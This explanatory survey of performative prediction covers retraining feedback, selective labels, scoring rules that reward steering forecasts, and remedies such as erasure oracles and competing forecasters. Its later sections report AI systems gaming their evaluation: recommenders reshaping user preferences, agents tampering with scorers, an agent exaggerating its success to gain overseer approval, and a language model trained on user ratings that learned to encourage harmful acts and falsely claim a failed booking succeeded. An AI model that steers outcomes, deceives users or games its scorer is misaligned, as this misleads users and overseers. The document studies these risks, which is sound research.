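Perdomo and colleagues prove that when a model has little influence on the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one, provided the loss is strongly convex and does not change too abruptly with the data. This is reassuring about accuracy, but the bound on the distance grows in proportion to ε, the strength of the influence, so it is least useful where influence is strong. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the smallest errors.

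The forecasts made on the way to a stable point can be more informative than the stable point. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to determine the strength of the feedback, b. The platform's first three forecasts were 0, 10 and 15. The second change was half the first, so b = 5/10 = 0.5, and the stable signal is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. Once the forecast settles, it stops changing, so a platform that keeps only its latest model can't do this calculation.

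The calculation also assumes that only the forecast changed between rounds. Suppose the clip became more popular after the first round, raising its stable signal from 10 to 12. The third forecast would be 17 instead of 15, and the same calculation would give feedback of 0.7 and a final forecast of about 33, when the forecast would actually settle at 24. Hardt notes that when the stable signal or the feedback varies over time, we can't work out the feedback from successive forecasts without further assumptions.

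### Retraining on accepted cases only

All of these results assume that the developer sees every outcome, but a lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a very small example to show that such missing outcomes can make retraining fail even when predictions have no influence at all.

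A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%, and every applicant would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone whose estimate is at least 50%.

If the lender could see everyone's outcome, retraining would give θ = 0. A higher θ raises the estimate for the 10% with x = 1 but lowers it for the 90% with x = −1, who also repay. The best compromise is an estimate of 50% for everyone, and the lender would then accept them all.

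Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0 and sees outcomes only for the people it accepts:

1. Applicants with x = −1 get an estimate below 50%, so the lender refuses them.
2. Applicants with x = 1 get an estimate above 50%. The lender accepts them, and they all repay.
3. The new training data contain only people with x = 1 who repaid. The higher θ is, the better it fits these data, so retraining raises θ to B.
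4. The new model accepts the same people, and the next round of retraining leaves it unchanged.

If B is 5, the final model gives the accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7% chance. It looks almost perfect on the lender's records, but it wrongly refuses nine in ten applicants. Retraining on accepted cases has taken it as far from the right answer as the range of θ allows. Its average logarithmic loss, the measure used to fit such models, is about 4.5 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 for the model that gives everybody 50%.

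The example proves only that this can happen, not that it usually does. Its model is too simple to represent everyone repaying. Most real models have a constant term that would allow this, but a lender still could not tell from the accepted tenth's repayments whether the refused applicants deserve the same estimate. The failure is an extreme version of the one facing Kilbertus and colleagues' new bank, whose first cut-off was so strict that the bank could never learn a better one.

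In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that retraining on data from several past rounds can converge in a wider range of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. The extra rounds do not help in the two-value example, however, because the records of applicants with x = −1 are blank in every round.

### Assuming the worst about refused applicants

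Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses what the lender does know about refused applicants, which is their features. It begins with bounds on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and in the absence of any other information these are 0% and 100%. Training then uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants. For refused applicants, it uses approximately the highest average loss that the bounds allow. (The method smooths the switch between the upper and lower bound, which keeps the loss strongly convex.)

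Suppose a refused applicant's chance of repaying is somewhere between 35% and 65%. The worst case for a model that predicts 80% is that the true chance is 35%, and for a model that predicts 20% it is 65%. Training on the worst case therefore discourages confident predictions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen.

In the two-value example, even bounds of 0% and 100% keep θ at about 0.1 instead of 5. The model's estimates are then 52.6% for applicants with x = 1 and 47.4% for the rest, much closer to the correct compromise of 50% for everybody. But 47.4% is still below the cut-off, so the lender makes the same decisions as before, refusing nine in ten applicants.

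To narrow the bounds, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar people have similar chances of repaying. A constant, L, limits how much that chance can change per unit of difference in the features. Suppose L is 0.15 and a refused applicant is one unit away from a group of accepted applicants, half of whom repaid. The refused applicant's chance must then lie between 35% and 65%. A second accepted group, two units away, might narrow this range. Each new model accepts somewhat different people, so the lender can tighten the bounds by combining the records from all rounds.

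If ordinary retraining with complete outcomes would converge to a stable model, the corrected version is guaranteed to end up within κ / (1 − η) of that model, where κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round and η is the ratio εβ/γ. If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the limit is 0.2. If η is 0.9, the limit rises to 1, because stronger feedback carries more of each round's error into the next. κ is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or has narrower bounds on their outcomes. The theorem does not prove that the corrected model settles, so the model may keep changing within this limit.

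The researchers tested the method in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants, using real data on American credit scores and repayment. The lender retrained its model 400 times and accepted everyone it estimated had at least a 50% chance of repaying. After each round, credit scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, and the changes were larger for people with higher estimates. Training also included a penalty for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

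The bounds for refused applicants soon narrowed to a width of about 10 percentage points, and the final bounds averaged 16% and 24%. The corrected model came closer to the stable model than any of the alternatives. Retraining on the last three rounds did almost exactly as badly as retraining on the latest accepted cases alone. A method that reweights accepted applicants by their chance of acceptance did not settle, probably because the lender used a fixed cut-off.

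In this test, the researchers gave the method the correct value of L. A real lender would not know it and could not learn it from accepted cases alone, because repayment might fall gradually as scores drop below the cut-off, or it might collapse, and the records of accepted applicants would be the same either way. The lender needs an expert's judgment or some outcomes from below the cut-off, for instance from applicants it accepts at random.

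The simulation also shows what happens when L is wrong. Distance here is the difference between the model's coefficients and the stable model's, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Value of L used | Distance from the stable model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 (half the correct value) | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 (50% too high) | 0.282 | 0.336 |
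| 0.287 (estimated from 2,000 random acceptances) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

The estimate in the last row is deliberately cautious, because too high a value only makes the bounds wider than necessary. It would have been 0.457 with 200 random acceptances and 0.207 with 10,000. Too low a value happened to give a better model here, but it removes the guarantee, because some applicants' true chances may then fall outside the bounds.

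The average loss barely changes from row to row, so the method works about as well with a poor guess at L, at least in this market. This also makes its advantage look modest. When the researchers strengthened the feedback, an existing method that fills in missing outcomes with the model's own estimates achieved about the same loss as training on complete outcomes, although its coefficients were further from the stable ones. The main benefit of the worst-case method is therefore its guarantee, which depends on a constant the lender has to get from another source.

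### When the test group reacts differently from everyone else

Developers often try a model on a small group before releasing it widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) examine how well the results carry over when people in the test group, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In one of their examples, a company tests a new route-planning model on drivers in San Francisco before offering it to the whole Bay Area.

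In the worst case, the test group makes the predictions come true and the wider population does the opposite. Suppose the video platform tests its forecasts in one city, where a forecast of p leads to 10 + p/2 hours of viewing, and retraining settles at 20 with no error. Viewers elsewhere are suspicious of promoted clips, so their viewing is 10 − p/2. When the platform releases the forecast of 20 to them, none of them watch the clip, and the error is 20. The forecast of 10 from the first round would have led to 5 hours of viewing, an error of 5. The extra rounds reduced the model's error in the test city but increased it everywhere else. Rodemann and colleagues call this an "empirical echo chamber".

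The researchers prove upper limits on how much a model's error can grow between the test group and the population. An important term in these limits is the share of people in the test group whose data changed after the predictions. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this share doesn't necessarily shrink as the group gets larger. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

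To show the size of the effect, the researchers used German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Employment offices in many countries try to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer those people training, which may help them find work sooner. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 people in the data, or 3%. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model's predictions. They calculated with 95% confidence that a retrained model's logarithmic loss would be at most about 0.3 higher in the population than in the sample. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this limit and the reactions for 0.29.

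A limit of 0.3 is loose. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives a loss of 0.69, so under this guarantee a model with a respectable loss of 0.4 in the sample could do no better than that in the population. The limit is a worst case that allows for the most misleading reactions possible. It is not a measured effect, since the records contained no real predictions. The calculation shows how little a developer can guarantee without knowing how people react, even when only 3% of them do.

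Rodemann and colleagues recommend releasing the first model, which was fitted before anyone had reacted, because it has the best guarantee in the population. The later rounds still help developers estimate how many people will react after the release. This advice is for developers who know nothing about what form the reaction will take. If the wider population reacts as the test group did, the retrained model may well be more accurate. The forecast of 20 would then be exactly right everywhere, and the forecast of 10 would be 5 hours too low.

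### Generative models trained on their own output

Language models are part of a similar loop, because developers train them on web pages that earlier models helped to write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Some researchers have predicted "model collapse", in which errors build up over generations of models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of this term in the literature and argue that many of the alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data in every round, which real developers don't do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that error keeps growing when synthetic data replace real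 data but levels off when they are added to them. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixtures still do harm unless the synthetic share becomes negligible. Both findings can hold, since error can level off and still be higher than with real data alone. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models and found that a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone, while training only on synthetic textbooks gave notably worse results. They tested a single round, so their experiments don't show what happens over many generations. Hardt's analysis suggests that even a modest share of real text can keep the loop stable. A sudden general collapse therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their real data.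 Schaeffer and colleagues consider the gradual disappearance of rare material a more serious threat, and it may barely change a model's average loss.

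## Does rewarding accuracy give a system a reason to steer outcomes?

Rewarding accuracy gives a system a reason to steer outcomes if its forecasts can affect them, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Whether the system ever steers toward the more predictable ones depends on how its developers train and select it.

### Scores that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and a forecaster announces the probability p. Under squared error, also called the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

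0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21.

The expected penalty is smallest when p is 0.3, so the forecaster does best by announcing what it believes. Announcing 10% to sound more confident would add 0.04 to the expected penalty. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest forecast always has a better expected score than any other forecast. A rule that penalized the absolute error would not be strictly proper, because the expected penalty here would be 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest when the forecaster announces 0%. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is strictly proper.

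The 0.21 in the formula is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives because the event is uncertain. It equals the probability that the event happens times the probability that it doesn't, so it is 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance and 0.09 when it has a 10% chance. The proof that honest forecasts score best assumes that the forecaster can't change this term.

### When the forecast moves the event

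Suppose a rating agency announces a probability p that a company will default on its debts. A high forecast deters lenders, so the true probability of default becomes 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Forecast | True probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 50% matches the default probability it produces, and it has the highest expected penalty of any forecast. A forecast of 0% is false, since the company then has a 10% chance of default. That mismatch adds 0.01 to the agency's expected penalty, but the company's future is easier to predict than under a 50% forecast, which lowers the penalty by 0.16. A forecast of 100% earns the same score as 0% and will probably ruin the company, yet squared error gives the agency no reason to prefer one to the other.

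If lenders react less strongly, so that the true probability is 0.3 + 0.4p, honest forecasting gives the lowest penalty. The self-consistent forecast is still 50%, with a penalty of 0.25, but announcing 0% or 100% now gives a penalty of 0.30.

Both examples have the form q = 0.5 + a(p − 0.5), where q is the true probability and the slope a is the strength of the reaction. The expected penalty has one part for the falsehood and one for the uncertainty:

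(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = (1 − a)²(p − 0.5)² + 0.25 − a²(p − 0.5)² = 0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)².

Moving the forecast away from 50% raises the penalty if *a* is below one half and lowers it if *a* is above one half. In the second case, the best forecast is 0% or 100%.

### Why honest forecasts rarely score best

With a slope below one half, the honest, self-consistent forecast is sure to score best only if it is 50%, where the event is most uncertain. For example, if the true probability is 0.24 + 0.4p, where p is the announced forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 40% and its expected penalty is 0.24. Announcing 20% makes the true probability 32% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.232, the lowest possible. The improvement is tiny, but this forecast is wrong by 12 percentage points.

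In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast self-consistent if it matches the probabilities that result from announcing it. They proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a different forecast sometimes scores better than the only self-consistent one. They also proved that if people's reactions are smooth but otherwise drawn at random, then under mild conditions a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never self-consistent. A very small falsehood can improve the score because the penalty for it grows with its square, while the gain from making the outcome more predictable grows in direct proportion to it.

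Oesterheld and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error of the best-scoring forecast. With squared-error scoring and two outcomes, that forecast differs from the true probability by at most half the slope, so a slope of 0.4 allows an error of up to 20 percentage points. The error reaches this limit if announcing p makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.4p, because the best-scoring forecast is then 0% for an event with a 20% chance. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly drawn reactions to the forecast, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared errors). These reactions were invented, so the simulations can't show how large the errors would be in practice.

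For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, but it must then penalize small mistakes much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error within one percentage point at a slope of 0.5, the rule used in the proof must penalize a small mistake about 65 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half. Any rule that makes the error this small is provably uneven in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

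Even a forecaster restricted to honest forecasts may have more than one to choose from. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual probability of a run. The expected penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An honest forecaster that wants a good score will therefore avoid 60%, but it can expect the same score from forecasting 90%, which would probably destroy the bank, as from forecasting 10%.

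### From a reason to a tendency

These results describe a forecaster that knows how people will react and chooses the forecast with the lowest expected penalty. Ordinary training fits a model to recorded outcomes, which it treats as fixed.

Suppose the rating agency starts by announcing 0% for many similar companies, in the case where the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8p. Repeated retraining moves its forecast to the stable value of 50%, which raises its expected penalty from 0.10 to 0.25. The agency has a reason to steer throughout retraining, because announcing 0% would keep the penalty at 0.10, but the retraining doesn't act on that reason.

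The result changes if the agency tries three models in separate markets, with announced forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%, and keeps whichever has the lowest penalty after a year. It will keep a model that steers outcomes, even though nobody designed or trained one to do so.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists selection of this kind as one of four routes to steering. A model might also learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data to seek accuracy and keep doing so once it can influence outcomes. Or developers might replace gradient-based training, which makes many small corrections to a model, with some other method.

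Some current forecasting systems learn only from events they couldn't have affected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a Brier-score reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model could search only for information published before each question's cutoff. No forecast could change an outcome, so the reward could not favor steering. But this doesn't rule out steering learned from historical data, because the training doesn't show what the model would do if investors began to act on its forecasts.

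A reward that covers a long period is riskier. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable.

### How a change in training brought steering out

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning systems act on an incentive to steer outcomes. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behavior. They call an incentive *present* if steering would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to steer, and *pursued* if the learner does steer. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

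The first test is a prediction problem with two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so the honest forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction raises the expected squared error by a little over 0.25 now and removes the uncertainty about the other number later. A learner fails the test if it makes the false prediction.

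The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. The researchers set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation represents steering because it gives up performance now to make the future more favorable.

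Learners trained the standard way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. The measure of performance had not changed, but the selection step kept copying the cooperators because a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

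The incentive can also appear without selection among a population of learners. The researchers tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It therefore mistook the effect of its previous action for the effect of its current one. A system can thus act in ways that raise its future rewards even when it is set to ignore them.

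Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them and leave if they dislike the results. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased the change in users' interests only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence.

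The researchers built the possibility of steering into all these environments, so the results can't show how common it is elsewhere. But they are good evidence that a developer can't tell from the reward alone whether a system will steer, because the method of training and selection also matters.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" proposes context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any steering it does. This nearly eliminated steering in the two tests, although ten learners with selection after every step still steered up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

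### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed removing the incentive to steer outcomes. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In their design, chance decides whether people see an answer. If they do, the oracle gets no reward. In a small share of cases, called erasures, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for how closely its answer matches what happens.

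A hidden forecast can't influence anyone, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle then has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world no longer affects its reward. If the company has a 30% chance of default when there is no forecast, the oracle will predict 30%, and neither 0% nor 100% would improve its score.

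A published forecast may still be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made a profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

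The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its forecast, which is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, ones they can act on to prevent the predicted outcome. A hospital, for instance, wants to know which patients will go into shock if nobody treats them. But hiding a forecast is in effect a holdout, so somebody must go without the warning. The oracle also learns only from hidden forecasts, so if one in 100 is hidden, 10,000 forecasts provide 100 training cases.

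The design assumes that nobody gets the answer another way, and this assumption is likely to fail first. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A doctor who can't see one model's forecast may well consult another model trained on similar records. The design also needs an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate.

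### Forecasts for each possible decision

Another remedy is to forecast what will happen under each decision instead of what will happen overall. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In a simplified world where distancing always works and cases always surge without it, any overall forecast is wrong. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. This remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision.

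Conditional forecasts have a correct answer, but an ordinary scoring rule may not reward giving it. Suppose a manager can choose between two projects and picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. Project A has a 50% chance and project B a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the manager picks A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

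The forecaster's record will look perfect, because it gave B a 25% chance and projects like B succeed 25% of the time. Its false statement about A will never be tested. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the forecaster now benefits from deciding which outcomes are never observed.

The example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that the problem has no solution if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that when forecasts may influence decisions in any way, no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, reliably rewards correct forecasts, even when they concern the decision that was taken.

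The manager can remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose the manager picks the project with the worse forecast in a random 10% of cases and divides each penalty by the probability of the choice that led to it. A lender can use the same reweighting after accepting some doubtful applicants at random. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of its expected penalties for both projects, whichever one its forecasts favor. This total is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 if it forecasts honestly, and 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275 if it falsely gives A a 20% chance.

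The first assumption to fail is that the decision-maker will actually take options that look bad. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) calls taking such options inefficient and proposes scoring forecasts of observable proxies for each option's consequences. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to choosing something terrible at random. Making such choices very rare would help, but a system would then need enormous amounts of data to learn from them.

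Boeken and colleagues offer a way to avoid random choices by penalizing only falsehood, not uncertainty. The scorer groups cases with the same forecast and decision, finds how often the event happened, and squares the difference between that frequency and the forecast, with a small correction for chance. In the rating agency's case, the penalty is then 0.01 for announcing 0% and zero for announcing 50%. This method needs repeated, comparable cases, so it suits loans much better than wars. It also removes the reward for lying about project A but doesn't punish the lie, because an honest and a dishonest forecaster would both be exactly right about the project the manager chose.

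A decision-maker could instead reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out. But the decision-maker must then define a good outcome, and according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), such rewards can make the forecaster honest only about the expected value of the option it recommends.

Sometimes a forecaster benefits from a particular decision, apart from its accuracy score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an AI agent that reports its chance of succeeding at a task, is scored on accuracy, and also gains if an overseer approves the task. They prove that the overseer's best approval rule gives some agents a reason to exaggerate, provided the gain from approval isn't too large. But the overseer can allow for this by raising the bar. Suppose it wants to approve only tasks with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval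 is worth as much to the agent as a 0.04 reduction in squared error. Exaggerating by 20 points raises the agent's expected squared error by exactly 0.2² = 0.04. If the overseer sets the bar at 80%, agents at or above 60% will clear it, by exaggerating if necessary, and the rest would lose more in accuracy than they would gain from approval. The first weak point is that the overseer has to know how much the agent values approval.

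### Paying forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision toward a predictable outcome, because doing so raises the others' scores just as much.

Suppose the manager choosing between projects A and B believes the more optimistic forecast for each. If both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance, the manager picks B and they tie. But either one could gain by telling the truth, because the manager would then pick A and the honest forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.25 against its rival's 0.34. Two dishonest forecasters therefore can't both be doing their best. Hudson proved that when every forecaster is doing its best given the others' forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best option and receives honest forecasts about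 it. Among rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition achieves that.

In Hudson's experiments, networks made predictions about eight possible actions in an artificial environment, and the training deliberately let them benefit from influencing which action was chosen. Without competition, their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but their forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and also removed steering that a network had already learned. In one version, it removed the steering faster than training that gave the network no opportunity to steer.

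The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and this assumption fails first. Suppose both forecasters know that A has a 50% chance. The first also knows that B has a 25% chance, but the second believes it is 55%. This time the manager averages the forecasts. If both report what they believe, B averages 40%, so the manager picks A and the forecasters tie. If the first forecaster instead claims that A has a 29% chance, A averages 39.5%, so the manager picks B. The first forecaster is exactly right about B and beats its rival by 0.09, and nobody tests its false claim about A. When forecasters know different things, each can gain by steering decisions toward the subjects it knows best.

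Hudson says differences in information are the main theoretical gap. In one version of the experiments, two slightly different predictions from the same network competed without leading to dishonesty. But such predictions differ far less than those of two companies with separate data.

### Leaving some kinds of influence out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing what the system optimizes. The designer marks part of the world, such as users' political views, as "delicate", and the system gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that part.

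In their simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short path.

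The designer can apply this to a recommender by estimating how users' interests would have developed under some default policy, such as random recommendations, and scoring the system as if they had developed that way. The researchers tested three versions in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, and all three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because swapping also made the recommender more accurate.

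But the drift continued under every version, and even random recommendations caused some, so removing the reason to steer doesn't remove the influence. The method assumes that the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. This assumption is the first to fail, and it failed in the researchers' own simulation, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method also needs a good causal model, because experiments alone can't reveal effects along a chosen causal path over more than one step. A designer can calculate those effects in a simulator but needs further assumptions to do so for real users.

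*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping every effect of deployment out of training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset, and no reward depends on what happens after anyone uses its predictions. They also may not choose between saved versions of the model by their error after deployment, which rules out the selection that would have kept a steering model at the rating agency. If any of several forecasts would come true if published, separate software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

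Bengio and colleagues prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error and training does not favor them by accident. They argue that both conditions are plausible, but they provide design requirements, not a finished training algorithm. The ban on feedback applies only within one training run. Developers may add the outcomes that followed a prediction to the dataset for the next run, so a predictor with no reason to steer could still learn from data that its predecessor's predictions had changed.

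## Have AI systems been seen steering the evidence that judges them?

Chatbots have won good ratings by flattering and misleading people, and AI agents have tampered with the programs that score them. Evidence that a forecaster has changed the event it predicted is much harder to find.

How much we can learn about a system from a case depends on why the system influenced the evidence. The influence may be a side effect that nobody selected for, a behavior that training rewarded, or something the system planned.

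| Grade of evidence | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A film site displays predicted ratings, and viewers' own ratings move toward them | A comparison between people who saw the prediction and people who didn't |
| Rewarded behavior | A chatbot becomes more flattering as its developers train it on users' ratings | A comparison between versions trained with and without that reward |
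| Planned behavior | An agent works out how its scorer operates, then sets out to fool it | Evidence that the agent acted because it expected to affect its score |

The grades describe the cause of the influence, not its size. A side effect on a billion people may matter more than one agent's plan to cheat on a test.

### Recommenders and the clicks they cause

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. Platforms usually score it on whether people click on, watch or buy what it shows them. People can only click on posts they see, so the recommender helped cause every click in its records.

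Even displaying a prediction can change the data used to judge it. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. Some users saw a predicted rating that the researchers had deliberately raised or lowered, and their new ratings moved toward it. A site that checked its predictions against those ratings would have overestimated its accuracy. This is firm evidence of a side effect, because the researchers controlled which predictions people saw.

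A recommender might also learn to change people's interests because the changed interests are easier to satisfy. Early evidence came from simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) rewarded a Q-learning algorithm for keeping simulated users engaged over a long period. The algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its first recommendations, then show them content that matched their new views.

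Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared an ordinary simulated recommender with one that paid a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They scored the recommendations in three ways, and higher scores are better:

| Whose preferences judge the recommendations | Ordinary recommender | Recommender with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
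| Users as the recommender had changed them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would have become with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A platform's own data would contain only the first row, where the ordinary recommender wins, even though its recommendations were worthless by users' original standards.

Both simulations show that training can produce this strategy if people react as the simulated users do. But the researchers wrote the rules for those reactions, so only field experiments can show how real people react.

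Several large field experiments have found that changing people's feeds or recommendations has little effect on their political opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave some of their nearly 9,000 participants politically slanted recommendations, which had little effect on their opinions.

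An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more, and some of their political views became more conservative. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may partly explain the null result at Meta, where participants had used the algorithm for years before the researchers removed it.

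These field experiments compare one feed with another without changing the recommender's reward. They can therefore show that a feed changes people, but not that the recommender learned to change people because doing so raised its reward.

### Language models trained to please simulated users

Researchers can test whether a reward causes manipulation by training a model on that reward and comparing its behavior before and after. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely, and the updated model started the next round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct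 also played the users, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied their ratings in one setting.

The researchers chose four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
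| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
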